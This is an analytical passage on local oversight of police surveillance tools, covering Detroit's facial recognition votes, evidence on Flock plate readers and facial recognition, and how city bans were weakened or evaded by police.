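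Detroit's city council approved this contract on 25 July 2017, according to the Detroit Financial Review Commission's *City Resolution 2017-18* (2017), a record from the state body that then oversaw the city's finances. On the same day, the council approved contracts for police vehicles, sidewalk repairs and demolitions. Pandey and Saxena write that the city signed the contract without public input or council approval, but they are wrong about the council. The police therefore did not bypass elected officials. The council voted for the software a year before any policy limited its use, and almost two years after the vote the Center on Privacy & Technology thought the system had still not had proper public scrutiny.

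Opposition grew in 2020, when the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams became public. In June, under pressure from activists, the council put off a decision on renewing the contract, according to VentureBeat's *Detroit's fight over policing and facial recognition is a microcosm* (2020). The contract ran out in July, but the police kept using the software, according to BridgeDetroit's *Detroit council approves facial recognition contract extension* (2020). On 29 September the council heard 32 speakers, most of them opposed, according to WWJ's *Detroit council OKs contract for controversial facial recognition software*. It then voted 6–3 to approve a two-year, $220,000 renewal.

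A "no" vote might not have ended the searches. Residents were arguing about whether Detroit should use facial recognition at all, but the city already owned the software, and the council was voting only on whether to pay for upgrades and maintenance. Clare Garvie, a Georgetown researcher who watched the meeting, said the police had hinted that they would keep using the software without updates, according to Input's *Detroit votes to re-up funding for inaccurate surveillance software*. This supports the sceptics more strongly than the wording of the debate does.

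Pandey and Saxena analyse the wording. Tawana Petty, a longtime organiser, told the council that the technology was "racially biased and being banned in predominately white cities". Councilmember James Tate, who voted for the renewal, said crime victims wanted "any and all tools that are possibly available". Pandey and Saxena argue that the council turned a charge about how the city treats its Black residents into a preference it could weigh against others.

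Their source for this exchange is a short WDET news story, *Detroit City Council Approves Facial Recognition Contract Extension Despite Opposition*, not the council's minutes. A reporter chose the two quotations, and nothing in the story indicates that Tate was answering Petty. Three members voted no, so at least some of the council took the objection seriously. The majority may have understood the demand and disagreed with it.

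The following May the council unanimously passed the Community Input Over Government Surveillance ordinance, sponsored by Mary Sheffield, one of the three who had voted no. The police must submit a proposed policy at least 30 days before a public hearing, according to the Tenth Amendment Center's *Detroit City Council Passes Ordinance to Create Oversight and Transparency* (2021). The City of Detroit's *CIOGS Surveillance Technology Process Outline* (2025) explains that the council must weigh costs, benefits and civil liberties, as in Oakland, and must also find that no group will suffer a disparate impact.

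That test is demanding on paper, but Detroit's ordinance waives it in "exigent circumstances", or emergencies. The ordinance does not define the term and lets officials handle such cases in private, according to BridgeDetroit's *Detroiters get oversight of surveillance technology, but is it enough*. Oakland's ordinance at least lists the kinds of emergency that qualify. Critics feared that Detroit's police would treat a protest as an emergency, WXYZ's *Facial recognition controversy* reported. Sheffield admitted to compromises but called the law a step in the right direction.

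Petty had supported the proposal early on but now saw a "predictable slippery slope", and told BridgeDetroit that she was "beyond exhausted" by the fight. Pandey and Saxena cite this remark as evidence that repeated testimony without a real answer wears down people's capacity to act politically. This is plausible, but one person's remark to a reporter is weak evidence. They also treat the emergency clause as an example of the trap, because making the law workable for the police also made it avoidable. Ordinary political bargaining produces loopholes too, and a later council could close this one by defining what counts as an emergency.

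Two years after the vote, BridgeDetroit reported that the law had "largely failed to create oversight". Police tools had multiplied, agencies had not reported enough data, and council members were working with community groups to reform the law. By 2025, however, agencies were filing reports. The fire department disclosed that it owned 14 drones, according to the City of Detroit's *City CIOGS Spec Reports and Documents*, and the police asked for approval of a phone-tracking device in the city's *Surveillance Technology Specification Report* (2025). Residents therefore get documents that they did not have in 2017, whether or not the council ever turns a request down.

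### What would count against the argument

Pandey and Saxena say their theory would be refuted if well-designed participation, with no outside legal authority behind it, had given a community real control over a public AI system in use. They found no such case. This test is much narrower than their argument. It excludes all the plate reader cancellations of 2025 and 2026, because a council that cancels a contract is using legal authority, and removing the cameras leaves no system in use to control.

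The paper's account of Oakland has a similar problem, because its theory can fit almost any imperfect success. It counts it as the trap when officials ignore residents, and also when residents win a binding law and the police break it. In the second case, the trap has moved from whether officials acknowledge opposition to whether they obey the law.

Pandey and Saxena say that demands not to deploy are missing from every official record in their study. But Southerland cites the Oakland privacy commission's minutes for its 2021 advice to suspend license plate readers, and the study's 22 documents include commission minutes from 2020 and 2021. The minutes explicitly recorded the demand, and the council did not adopt it. Better records would not have given residents the council majority they lacked.

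Cancellations do help test the broader claim that official approval entrenches surveillance. If it does, cities should find it harder to drop a tool they approved through a formal process. San Diego has a strict ordinance, yet its council voted to drop Flock's cameras three years after approving them. The coalition could fairly reply that the vote was due to organisers rather than the ordinance. Officials can also refuse a system without using the review process. Seattle's mayor, Katie Wilson, paused new police cameras in two neighbourhoods in 2026, according to PubliCola, a local news site. A proper test would compare similar cities with and without ordinances, and count proposals that police withdrew as well as those that councils refused.

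An assessment of local oversight would also have to count delay. Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*, credit surveillance ordinances with slowing police purchases. This is a more favourable view than Saxena took a year later with Pandey. Delay can also help the police. In San Francisco, a backlog of reviews let officers keep using unreviewed tools, and Southerland found that only two of the department's 44 listed technologies had an approved policy.

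A process that refuses very little can still produce evidence for later challenges. Seattle's inventory revealed that the transport department was tracking people's movements through their Wi-Fi devices, which at least one member of the advisory group had not known. Oakland's commission found that a crime analysis program it was reviewing could also predict crime, which prompted the city to ban crime prediction software. When a resident's records request showed that a Seattle detective had used Clearview AI, a facial recognition service, critics could cite a specific violation of the ordinance. Advocates later won a countywide ban. A proposed $75,000 grant for cameras in Oakland's Chinatown fell through after the commission signalled its opposition, and the money went to street lighting.

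Southerland concludes that opponents should use these laws as a "ratchet", pressing for a new restriction after each disclosure. The article suggests giving public defenders a larger role in the reviews, because they know the technology from their cases and have reason to doubt police claims about it. Pandey and Saxena similarly want cities to fund independent reviewers and publish residents' demands not to deploy a technology. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition still rejects any official approval process, but it does use public records requests. Through one, it learned that an ACLU official had sent a draft of the ACLU's model law to a Los Angeles deputy police chief and asked for suggestions.

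## The case for police use of the tools

Opponents of police surveillance often turn out in large numbers when a council discusses it. More than two dozen people spoke when Asheville, North Carolina, ended its Flock contract in August 2026, and nearly all opposed the cameras, according to Cardinal & Pine's *Asheville City Council votes to end Flock camera contract 'immediately'*. "Do you all care what happens next when it comes to safety?" asked Sheneika Smith, one of two council members who voted to keep the contract. She thought the crowd had forgotten vulnerable residents who might rely on cameras to feel safe.

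Police chiefs, mayors and vendors make similar arguments elsewhere. They say the tools solve serious crimes and that the people most exposed to crime rarely come to hearings. They conclude that elected officials should decide because, unlike campaigners, they answer to all voters.

Plate readers are most useful when the police have few other leads. *Council Committee Approves Reauthorization of License Plate Readers for San Diego Police* (Bremer, 2025) reports that the lieutenant in charge of the city's system told a council committee it can turn a vague description of a vehicle into the exact car, so officers don't have to stop many other drivers. If so, the cameras spare innocent people an encounter with the police, though a false alert can cause one. The cameras can also help police avoid dangerous car chases. In one case described in the City of San Francisco's *San Francisco Police Using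 New Technology to Target Auto Break-Ins*, a Flock alert led police to a suspect's car, a drone filmed a burglary and followed the car across the city, and officers arrested three people without a chase.

### San Diego's results

The San Diego Police Department publishes more detail than most departments because the city's surveillance ordinance requires an annual report. The figures below cover about 500 Flock cameras and come from the department's *Revised Annual Report Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR)* (2025) and its later *Annual Surveillance Report* (2025).

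| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Searches of plate data | more than 140,000 | more than 244,000 |
| Cases in which the readers played a "key role" | 294 | 361 |
| Arrests | 208 | 269 |
| Stolen vehicles recovered | 223 | 259 |
| Firearms recovered | 10 | 12 |
| Value of stolen property recovered | about $3 million | about $3.1 million |

San Diego's license plate reader system costs about $2 million a year, according to Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use*. The police credit it with helping to find a missing man with dementia and catch a suspect in the attempted kidnapping of two children. They also say it aided a third of the city's 35 homicide investigations in 2024, and that they could not have solved four of those cases without it.

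Those four homicides are the reports' best argument for the cameras. If the police are right, many residents would consider those cases alone worth $2 million a year. The homicide count is also the only figure that accounts for what would have happened without the cameras, although it relies on the department's own judgment. The 2025 results include no equivalent number.

Most of the arrests were for less serious crimes. In a September presentation, the San Diego Police Department (2025) said that more than 310 of about 390 arrests since the programme began were of suspected car thieves.

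### Why counts of arrests do not show an effect

Nobody knows how many of the 361 cases in 2025 the police would have solved without the cameras, and the department's report doesn't show it. If detectives would have solved 300 of them anyway, through witnesses, phone records or shop security footage, the cameras made the difference in 61 cases, but if detectives would have solved only 50, the cameras made the difference in 311.

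San Diego's privacy board raised a related problem when it commented on a draft of the 2024 report, asking the police to explain the 140,000 searches given the much smaller number of arrests and recoveries. Officers made about 480 searches in 2024 for every case in which the readers played a key role, and about 680 in 2025. One investigation can involve many searches, and a search that rules out a suspect is also useful, so these ratios are not failure rates. But the number of searches grew by about 74% from 2024 to 2025, while the number of cases they helped grew by 23%.

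In its *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025), the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board told the council that the benefits were hard to weigh against the risks because the city lacked historical data. The board asked whether the police had any older figures on how often they closed cases, and said even imperfect data might help.

Falling crime is also weak evidence without a comparison. In Inside San Diego's *City Council to Hold Annual Review*, Mayor Todd Gloria cited a 20% drop in vehicle theft in 2024 in support of the cameras. But vehicle theft was falling in many cities. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Crime Trends in U.S. Cities* reports a 27% drop in 2025 across the cities it covers, and in its own summary of that year's crime figures, San Diego described the local trend as similar to that of other US cities.

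San Francisco's leaders also credit cameras for a steep fall in car crime, as Rosalsky (2026) reported in *San Francisco's car crime has plunged. How much credit does Flock deserve?* In the first half of 2024, with 100 of 400 planned plate readers in place, then-mayor London Breed said they were helping to sustain a 33% drop in property crime, according to the City of San Francisco's *San Francisco's New Public Safety Camera Technology Delivering Early Results*. GrowSF, a local political group that praises the city's tougher policing, reported in *Car Break-Ins Fall 88% From 2017 Peak* (2026) that thefts from vehicles fell by 78% in San Francisco between 2022 and 2025, compared with 37% across California. It found that the sharp drop began in September 2023, before the cameras arrived, when police launched an operation against organised theft crews. The cameras may have helped later, but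 they cannot have started the decline.

Critics make the same kind of comparison. Jalopnik's *5,000 Flock Cameras Cover Atlanta, Yet The Police Are Resolving Fewer Crimes* contrasts the number of cameras in Atlanta with the falling share of crimes solved there. Atlanta might have solved even fewer without the cameras.

### What the plate reader studies found

A randomised trial avoids this problem by using chance to decide which places get the tool, so that the two groups should otherwise be alike. The main trials of plate readers tested units mounted on patrol cars and found modest results. Cynthia Lum and colleagues at George Mason University sent cars with readers to places where thieves often stole vehicles and detected no effect on theft, according to City Journal, a magazine published by the conservative Manhattan Institute. In *Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona* (2012), officers with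 readers made more arrests and recovered more stolen vehicles, but theft fell only after officers checked plates by hand. In a third trial, in 2017, police sent cars with readers to crime hot spots in a large suburban area for 15 to 30 minutes at a time. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy rates that trial's effects as mixed in its *Evidence-Based Policing Matrix*.

Those trials provide little evidence about the cameras cities now debate, which are fixed to poles and watch a road continuously. *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations* (Koper and Lum, 2019) examines a network of nearly 100 fixed readers in one city. Police solved more car thefts and robberies after the readers were installed, especially where they were concentrated. The improvement was not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for other factors, so it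 could be due to chance.

The largest study came out in 2026. Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, criminologists and former police officers, obtained Flock's records of when 216 police agencies switched on their first camera and combined them with FBI crime data. They compared changes in those agencies with changes in about 1,800 agencies of similar size over the same months. If theft fell by 20% in towns with new cameras and by 10% in similar towns without them, they would attribute the difference to the cameras. This method works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the cameras.

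In the first year after the cameras went live, vehicle theft fell by about 11% relative to the comparison agencies, and the rate at which police solved thefts by arrest rose by about 16%. The second gain is small in absolute terms. American police made an arrest in 8.2% of reported vehicle thefts in 2023, and a 16% increase would raise that to about 9.5%, or roughly 13 more solved thefts per thousand. Among stolen cars that were eventually found, the typical recovery came about six hours sooner. There was no overall improvement across all stolen vehicles, and Mourtgos and Adams note in City Journal that most recovered cars are found by their owners or turn up abandoned or crashed.

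Matthew West of the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that has sued over Flock cameras, thinks even these results may overstate the effect. West (2026) points out in *ALPRs and Vehicle Theft* that arrest rates began to rise three months before the cameras went live, and that thefts were already falling in the four months before launch. A department worried about car theft might assign more detectives and buy cameras in the same campaign, and the estimated effect of the cameras would then include some of the effect of the detectives' work. Mourtgos and Adams acknowledge this problem for the arrest rate.

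West considers another of the study's measures more credible, the ratio of vehicle theft to other property crime. This ratio had moved similarly in both groups of agencies before the cameras arrived, then fell by 5.2% in the places that installed them. Together, the two estimates imply that other property crime also fell there, by roughly 6%. If the cameras did not cause that fall, about half of the 11% drop in vehicle theft probably came from something broader. If cameras also deter burglars who arrive by car, the ratio understates the cameras' effect. A reasonable reading of the study is that cameras reduced vehicle theft by between 5% and 11%, but the earlier trends mean that the effect could be smaller. Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026) reports only the larger figure. The company supplied the installation records but did not fund the research.

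None of these studies tests whether fixed plate readers help solve homicides or kidnappings, the cases that supporters cite most often. Such crimes are much rarer than car theft, so any effect on solving them would be harder to detect.

### Facial recognition and violent crime

London had 97 murders in 2025, its lowest rate per resident on record. The Metropolitan Police commissioner, Mark Rowley, named facial recognition as one of several reasons, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. As with San Diego's car thefts, the total cannot show how much each reason contributed.

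*Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025) offers better evidence. It covers 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 and uses the same general method as the Flock study, comparing cities that adopted the technology at different times. Felony violence and homicide rates fell in cities that adopted facial recognition, and there was no sign that racial gaps in arrests for violent crime widened. The reductions were larger in cities that adopted it earlier.

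The study interprets that last result as a sign that the benefit grows with time. But facial recognition was far less accurate in the 2000s than it is now, so it is surprising that early adopters gained the most. They may also have been quicker to improve their policing in other ways. Gao's student thesis on Chicago linked the technology to less vehicle theft but found no connection with homicide, robbery or assault.

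The evidence on race is also mixed. Johnson, Johnson and McCurdy (2022) compared 1,136 cities in 2016 and found that police use of facial recognition contributed to wider racial gaps in arrests, with higher arrest rates for Black residents. The later study followed cities over time, which is usually better than comparing them in a single year for separating a tool's effect from existing differences between cities. But its finding applies only to arrests for violent crime.

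Departments could make this research easier by recording what happens after a search. Detroit's police told BridgeDetroit that they had no figures on how often facial recognition had led to an arrest or conviction.

### Flock's claim about solved crime

Flock Safety makes the boldest claims about what the cameras achieve. In February 2024 it announced in *10% of Reported Crime in the U.S. Is Solved Using Flock Technology* (2024) that its products help solve 10% of all reported crime in the United States, or more than 700,000 crimes a year.

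Flock Safety's *How Many Crimes Do Automated License Plate Readers (ALPRs) Solve, Anyway?* used a 2023 survey of the company's police customers and a statistical model to relate the number of Flock devices per officer to the share of crimes that a department solved. This correlation doesn't show that the cameras solved the crimes, because departments with many cameras per officer may also have more money or easier cases.

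Two Flock employees wrote the study and consulted two academics, according to IPVM's *Flock Exploiting the Use of Academics in Study, Reports 404 Media*. One of the academics, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, later said, "I personally would have done things much differently." In *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*, Nhan told 404 Media that police records were too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistical analysis.

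Flock Safety's *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026) estimates that its technology assisted in 20% of the cases that police solved in its customers' areas. Despite the higher percentage, this is a smaller claim than Flock made two years earlier, when it had fewer customers and put the figure at 10% of reported crime nationwide. Flock says its customers' areas account for at least 40% of the country's crime, so 20% of their solved cases would be about 8% of solved cases nationwide, assuming that police elsewhere solve crimes at a similar rate. Most reported crimes go unsolved, so that is at most about 4% of reported crime.

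The 20% figure comes from 307 agencies that estimated how often Flock had helped them. Flock then used FBI data to give larger departments' answers more weight. This makes the average more representative, but each answer is still a customer's guess. Flock does describe its national totals as "directional estimates" and invites researchers to criticise its methods.

In the same survey, 42% of agencies thought Flock was involved in at least half of their stolen vehicle recoveries. They may be right even though Mourtgos and Adams found no overall improvement in recovery, because officers may now be using cameras to find cars that would have been found without them.

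### Who speaks for the public?

Smith's complaint about the crowd in Asheville has some support. Seattle's review of who commented on its surveillance tools also suggested that the commenters were unrepresentative, and public meetings on other subjects have the same problem. Katherine Levine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer, political scientists at Boston University, matched speakers at Massachusetts planning meetings with voter records and found that the speakers were older than other voters and more likely to be men and homeowners. People who work evenings or care for children may have strong views that a council never hears.

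Some of the absent residents clearly want cameras, but it does not follow that the rest do. In Richmond, California, the president of a neighbourhood merchants' association led a rally of small business owners with signs such as "We need Flock Safety cameras!", according to *Richmond Cut Its Crime Cameras. Car Thefts Jumped 33%* by Garry's List, a website that campaigns for the cameras. In San Diego, nearly everyone who answered a call for readers' opinions in Times of San Diego favoured the city's cameras, but most of those quoted lived or worked in La Jolla and the beach neighbourhoods. That stretch of coast is outside council districts 4, 8 and 9, where the cameras are densest, according to Tamrat. The supporters in the newspaper were not a representative sample of the city, and neither were the speakers who came to the November 2026 hearing as Luke Skywalker and Princess Leia, whom McWhinney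 (2026) described in *San Diego City Council Cans Surveillance Cams*.

Polls reach people who do not attend hearings. In a Pew Research Center survey in November 2021, before the Flock cancellations, 46% of American adults thought widespread police use of facial recognition would be good for society, 27% thought it would be bad and 27% were unsure. About two-thirds also expected the police to use it to monitor Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods much more than other neighbourhoods. Many people evidently hold both views, so a question about solving crime and a question about fairness could produce very different results.

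In March 2024, San Francisco voters expanded the police's surveillance powers, five years after the city passed one of the country's strictest surveillance laws. Proposition E, which Mayor London Breed put on the ballot, passed with about 54% of the vote. It made public cameras and drones easier for the police to use, and let them try a new surveillance technology for up to a year before sending a policy to the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature. The measure also loosened the rules on car chases and reduced officers' paperwork, so some people may have voted for it for reasons unrelated to surveillance.

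The result still shows that a large liberal city can choose to give its police more freedom. Fear of crime influenced such decisions in those years. New Orleans reconsidered its facial recognition ban in 2022 after reported homicides rose 67% over two years (Dave, 2022, *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises*). By November 2026, when voters in League City and York rejected plate readers, the argument had shifted towards privacy and data sharing.

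If elected officials speak for the public, they also do so when they remove cameras. Asheville's vice mayor, Antanette Mosley, voted to keep the Flock contract partly because the decision felt "deeply political" so close to an election. The mayor, who had proposed ending the contract, and three council members, including Mosley and Smith, were seeking re-election that November. But elections are supposed to make officials pay attention to voters, and the police side relies on this when it says councils have more authority than campaigners.

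Opponents reply that support for the cameras depends on what people know about them. One resident who told Times of San Diego that the plate readers were "great" added that the police should not use them to track immigrants. Another, a Neighborhood Watch coordinator, said the police had made it clear that they would not share data with the federal government for any reason. That had been the department's policy only since May 2025. The department's own report says that it had previously shared plate data with eight federal and out-of-state agencies, and that all the cases involved serious crimes and none concerned immigration. Bremer reported that Flock had also left on, for three weeks, a setting that opened San Diego's data to other California agencies.

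By November 2026, residents had also learned that San Diego police had searched plate data on an officer and on a domestic violence victim, according to The Dispute Index's *San Diego plate reader internal affairs searches and shutoff vote* (2026). Hindmon and Rusch reported that several council members had changed their position by the final vote, as concern about privacy and police abuse grew.

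Mourtgos and Adams think that removing the cameras would not end abuse and that the answer is better supervision. Officers misused police databases long before Flock existed. In 2016 the Associated Press counted more than 325 cases over three years in which police agencies had fired, suspended or forced someone out for such misuse. Mourtgos and Adams want mandatory audits by an outside body, limits on data storage, and access to the data for independent researchers. The FBI audits the agencies that use its own databases and can cut off those that break the rules, but no outside body has equivalent power over plate readers.

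## Did facial recognition bans bind the police?

Audits and storage limits still let the police use a surveillance tool. Between 2019 and 2021, about 20 American cities went further and banned their police from using facial recognition. The bans seem to have stopped most of these cities from running their own systems, but they were much less effective at stopping officers from using someone else's.

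### How the bans spread

San Francisco passed the first ban in May 2019, as part of its surveillance ordinance. Local opposition was minimal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition technology tools* (2019). Somerville, Massachusetts, and Oakland followed that summer.

More cities passed bans after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020. Boston and Austin both did so that June, Austin in a resolution that also restricted tear gas, chokeholds and no-knock warrants. Councils often cited the technology's higher error rates for people with darker skin, and Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Detroit had just become public.

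Portland, Oregon, went furthest with its September 2020 ban, which also covers private businesses open to the public, such as restaurants. Amazon spent $12,000 lobbying against stricter rules there, the first time it had lobbied the city, according to The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021). Oregon's bankers wanted an exception so they could give the police evidence about robberies.

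The movement stalled after 2021. About 18 cities had bans by the end of 2020 and five more followed in 2021, but none did in 2022 or 2023, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. In 2024 the Security Industry Association, a trade group, counted 21 cities and the state of Vermont. The counts disagree partly because there is no standard definition of a ban. The trade group counted votes to prohibit the technology, so its figure may also include cities that later relaxed their rules. About 20 city bans were probably still in force in late 2026, but this is an estimate.

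### What the bans forbid

A ban can forbid the police to own facial recognition software, use it, or act on the results of someone else's search. The last prohibition often matters most because many local departments never had their own software and, as EFF points out, turned to state agencies for searches.

The Markup examined 17 bans in early 2021. In six of the cities, officials said the police could still get facial recognition results from outside sources. The table compares those six with three cities that had stricter rules.

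| City | Outside results the police could still use |
|---|---|
| Pittsburgh, Boston and Alameda | Those from other government agencies |
| Madison | Those from other government agencies and businesses |
| Easthampton | Those from other police agencies, but not businesses |
| Northampton | Those from agencies and businesses, according to its police chief |
| San Francisco | None, according to its police department in 2021 |
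| Austin | None, unless the city manager approves an exception for imminent danger |
| New Orleans (2020 law) | Only those the city had neither requested nor known about |

Pittsburgh's law exempts technology that another government entity operates. Before the vote, council member Ricky Burgess told colleagues that the city's police were already running facial recognition searches through the state. "We have no control over it whatsoever," he said, calling the bill "window dressing". A Pittsburgh police spokesperson said in 2024 that the department did not use facial recognition.

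In Northampton, Massachusetts, the two sides disagreed about whether the law let the police use facial recognition results from outside sources. The ACLU's Chad Marlow said it did not, because it barred them from spending any resources on facial recognition, including staff time.

Some officials wanted exceptions to the bans. Massachusetts governor Charlie Baker insisted on them before signing a statewide restriction, and later cited the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol as an example of why the police needed facial recognition.

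### Searches by other agencies

The first public test of San Francisco's ban came in September 2020, when the San Francisco Chronicle reported on a man arrested over an illegal gunshot. Officers had sent other agencies a bulletin with the suspect's photograph. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a partnership of federal, state and local agencies, ran the photograph through facial recognition software and sent back a name. The police said that officers had already recognised the man and that nobody had asked for the search. But the centre's director told The Markup that it runs a face search whenever it gets an identification request, so sending out a photograph was enough to trigger a search. In January 2021 a police spokesperson said the department could not use such identifications in future.

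MacMillan (2024) reported in The Washington Post that San Francisco police had also directly requested at least five facial recognition searches since the ban. Two officers asked a regional intelligence centre to identify suspects in 2020 and 2021, and one of them also asked the police in neighbouring Daly City. None of the searches produced a match. The department acknowledged that the requests had broken the law, and its internal investigators examined all five. It would not say whether it had disciplined anyone, and the city imposed no consequences on the department.

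Chesa Boudin, a former San Francisco district attorney, told the Post that the police commonly sent "be on the lookout" fliers to nearby agencies, which might then search the faces without an explicit request. The department called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". The 2020 case shows that the method could work, but not that officers used it deliberately or often.

Austin's police received the results of at least 13 facial recognition searches from Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away that subscribed to Clearview AI. Austin officers explicitly asked for six of the searches between May 2022 and January 2024. Leander sent the results of at least seven others without a clear request. One Austin detective wrote that the robbery unit had recommended a particular Leander officer, so more than one person knew of the arrangement.

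Some of Austin's searches found matches. At least two men whom officers identified this way were awaiting trial when the Post published its story. A police spokeswoman said the department had never authorised the searches and would review them for violations.

Austin's resolution already forbade using "information obtained" from facial recognition. San Francisco's police admitted that their requests were illegal too. Better wording would have closed the gap in Pittsburgh, but Austin and San Francisco needed a way to find out what their officers were doing.

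### New Orleans

New Orleans denied for years that its police used facial recognition. In early November 2020, the city told the ACLU of Louisiana that "The Police Department does not employ facial recognition software." This was true only in that the department did not own any. Later that month The Lens, a local news site, revealed that the FBI and the Louisiana State Police were running searches for the city's detectives. Emails the city then released contained a formal procedure for requesting searches from the state. Police superintendent Shaun Ferguson said, "I had no idea we even had access to this."

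The council banned the technology that December by 6 votes to 1, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing and other surveillance*. The law covered searches by other agencies as well as the city's own. But it was much weaker than the version council member Jason Williams had drafted with Eye on Surveillance, a residents' group. Their draft required approval and regular reports for every surveillance system the city used. The council removed those requirements, and it was unclear how the city would enforce what remained.

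The New Orleans ban lasted about 19 months. In July 2022, during a surge in violent crime, the council voted 4–2 to let the police request facial recognition searches when investigating violent crimes, Police Magazine (2022) reported. The mayor and several civic groups supported the change. *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech* (French, 2025) reports that officers could use retrospective searches only as a last resort. They had to work from still images and report each use to the council, and they could not solicit alerts from outside providers, according to the Metropolitan Crime Commission's *Face Value*.

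Yet officers were soon receiving live alerts from Project NOLA, a nonprofit founded by former police detective Bryan Lagarde. Its network has about 5,000 cameras on homes, businesses and churches, and about 200 of the cameras can recognise faces, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*. When authorities publicly announced that they wanted someone for a felony, Lagarde and another supervisor added that person to a watchlist. If a camera then found a possible match, an app sent officers the location. Lagarde dates the system to 2022, while French says the first facial recognition cameras went up in 2023.

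Project NOLA had no formal agreement with the city, so the council had no contract to vote on. At least 34 arrests followed the alerts, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real time facial recognition legislation*. The police did not tell the council about any of them and left them out of the quarterly reports that city law required.

In April 2025, Ferguson's successor, Anne Kirkpatrick, suspended the alerts after concluding that they probably broke the 2022 ordinance. She first stopped them in the district that includes the French Quarter, then across the city a few weeks later, according to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*. The Washington Post revealed the arrangement in May. Lagarde told Michigan Public (2025) that Project NOLA had been open about facial recognition from the start, but the story surprised many people in the city.

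Williams, who had drafted the original ban, was by then the district attorney and defended Project NOLA, likening a call from Lagarde about a crime to one from a neighbour looking out of a window. The analogy is fair for a tip about a crime in progress, but it doesn't cover checking every passer-by's face against a watchlist, which the council had not authorised.

On 16 May, ten men escaped from the city's jail, and Project NOLA's cameras helped find at least one of them. Kirkpatrick cited the escape when asking the council to allow live alerts, ideally from a system the city ran itself. Council members Eugene Green and Oliver Thomas proposed an ordinance that would have allowed live facial recognition in searches for missing people and investigations of 49 crimes, from murder to purse snatching.

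The proposal prohibited using the data for immigration enforcement, but a Louisiana law that took effect on 1 August 2025 made it a felony for local officials to refuse certain requests from federal immigration agencies. Officers could therefore have had to break either the city's law or the state's. Thomas, who was running for mayor, withdrew the ordinance in August after several postponements. A campaign spokesperson cited the state law and a need for further study.

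The withdrawal left the 2022 rules in place but did not end live facial recognition in New Orleans. In September 2025, Lagarde said that Project NOLA was still sending matches to the state police and federal agencies. The state police patrol the city, so a person in the French Quarter could still trigger an alert to an officer nearby. In September 2026, New Orleans refused money from a $300 million federal programme for high-tech policing, according to *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police* (Ludwig, 2026), but that decision did not settle the question of live alerts.

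### Why the bans failed

These failures had several, sometimes overlapping causes. Journalists uncovered many of the failures, though they often relied on documents that a public records law or an ordinance had forced the police to produce.

| Cause | Main examples | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|
| The wording covers only the city's own system | Pittsburgh, Boston, Alameda, Madison | A council member in Pittsburgh; The Markup in the other cities |
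| A private group runs the system | New Orleans | The Washington Post |
| Breaking the ban has no clear penalty | San Francisco, Austin | The Washington Post, using police records |
| Nobody has the job of checking | San Francisco, New Orleans | City auditors in San Francisco; The Washington Post in New Orleans |
| Elected officials weaken or repeal the ban | Virginia, New Orleans | Nobody needed to, because the votes were public |

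Private systems are hard to check because a nonprofit or a shop does not normally have to answer public records requests. Lagarde says the people who host Project NOLA's cameras provide oversight, since they can switch the cameras off if they lose trust in Project NOLA. But the hosts do not represent the people the cameras scan. Rite Aid, Home Depot and Walmart had also used or tested facial recognition by 2021, and an officer who gets a tip from a shop may not know that it began with a face match.

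San Francisco lets people sue over violations of its surveillance ordinance that affect them, but they must first complain in writing and give the city 30 days to correct the problem. This process is better suited to correcting a missing document than a search that has already happened. Brian Hofer of Secure Justice, who helped write the law, says the police ignored every such letter. Secure Justice sued in 2024, alleging at least 60 violations, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*.

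Such lawsuits may become harder to bring. According to San Francisco Public Press' *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF*, Supervisor Matt Dorsey introduced a bill in September 2025 that would create large financial barriers to suing, and it was still pending in July 2026. EFF considers the right to sue essential because officials who oversee other officials rarely have enough resources.

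San Francisco also had nobody assigned to monitor compliance, according to the 2025 audit by the San Francisco Controller's Office. The police owned 22 of the 31 older technologies that still lacked approved policies. The San Francisco Administrative Code requires any department that possesses facial recognition technology to certify each year that it has followed the ban. That requirement appears not to cover a department that has no such technology but asks a neighbouring agency to run searches. In July 2026 the city's supervisors considered reducing audits of surveillance technology from once a year to once every five years.

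The ordinance did help in one way, by requiring the police to report on their surveillance technology. The five searches appeared in one of those reports, which Hofer gave to the Post. In Austin, reporters had to piece the story together from public records and documents that confidential sources gave them.

Some bans failed in a different way, through repeal. Virginia ended its ban on local police use in July 2022, a year after approving it, and replaced it with guidelines that allow broad police use, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition moratoriums, bans and un-bans wash across the United States*. Dave linked such reversals to rising crime and more lobbying by developers. Opponents of facial recognition lost in Virginia, but elected officials made the decision openly. San Francisco's voters also loosened their city's surveillance rules in 2024. These votes show that bans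 can be short-lived, but they don't show that the police escaped public control. New Orleans does provide evidence of that, because its police appear to have broken the looser rules as well.

### Does silence mean compliance?

There are no prominent reports of breaches for most of the other bans. The Markup found no acknowledged loophole in 11 of the 17 bans it examined. Some of the cities with these bans may have stopped using facial recognition.

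A lack of reported breaches is stronger evidence that police obeyed a ban when breaches are more likely to become public. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a city's police have broken its ban, and a 20% chance that a breach would come to light within a few years. If no breach is reported in that time, the chance that police broke the ban falls only to about 44%. If breaches came to light 90% of the time, it would fall to about 9%. These figures are illustrative, but the known cases suggest that the chance of discovery is low.

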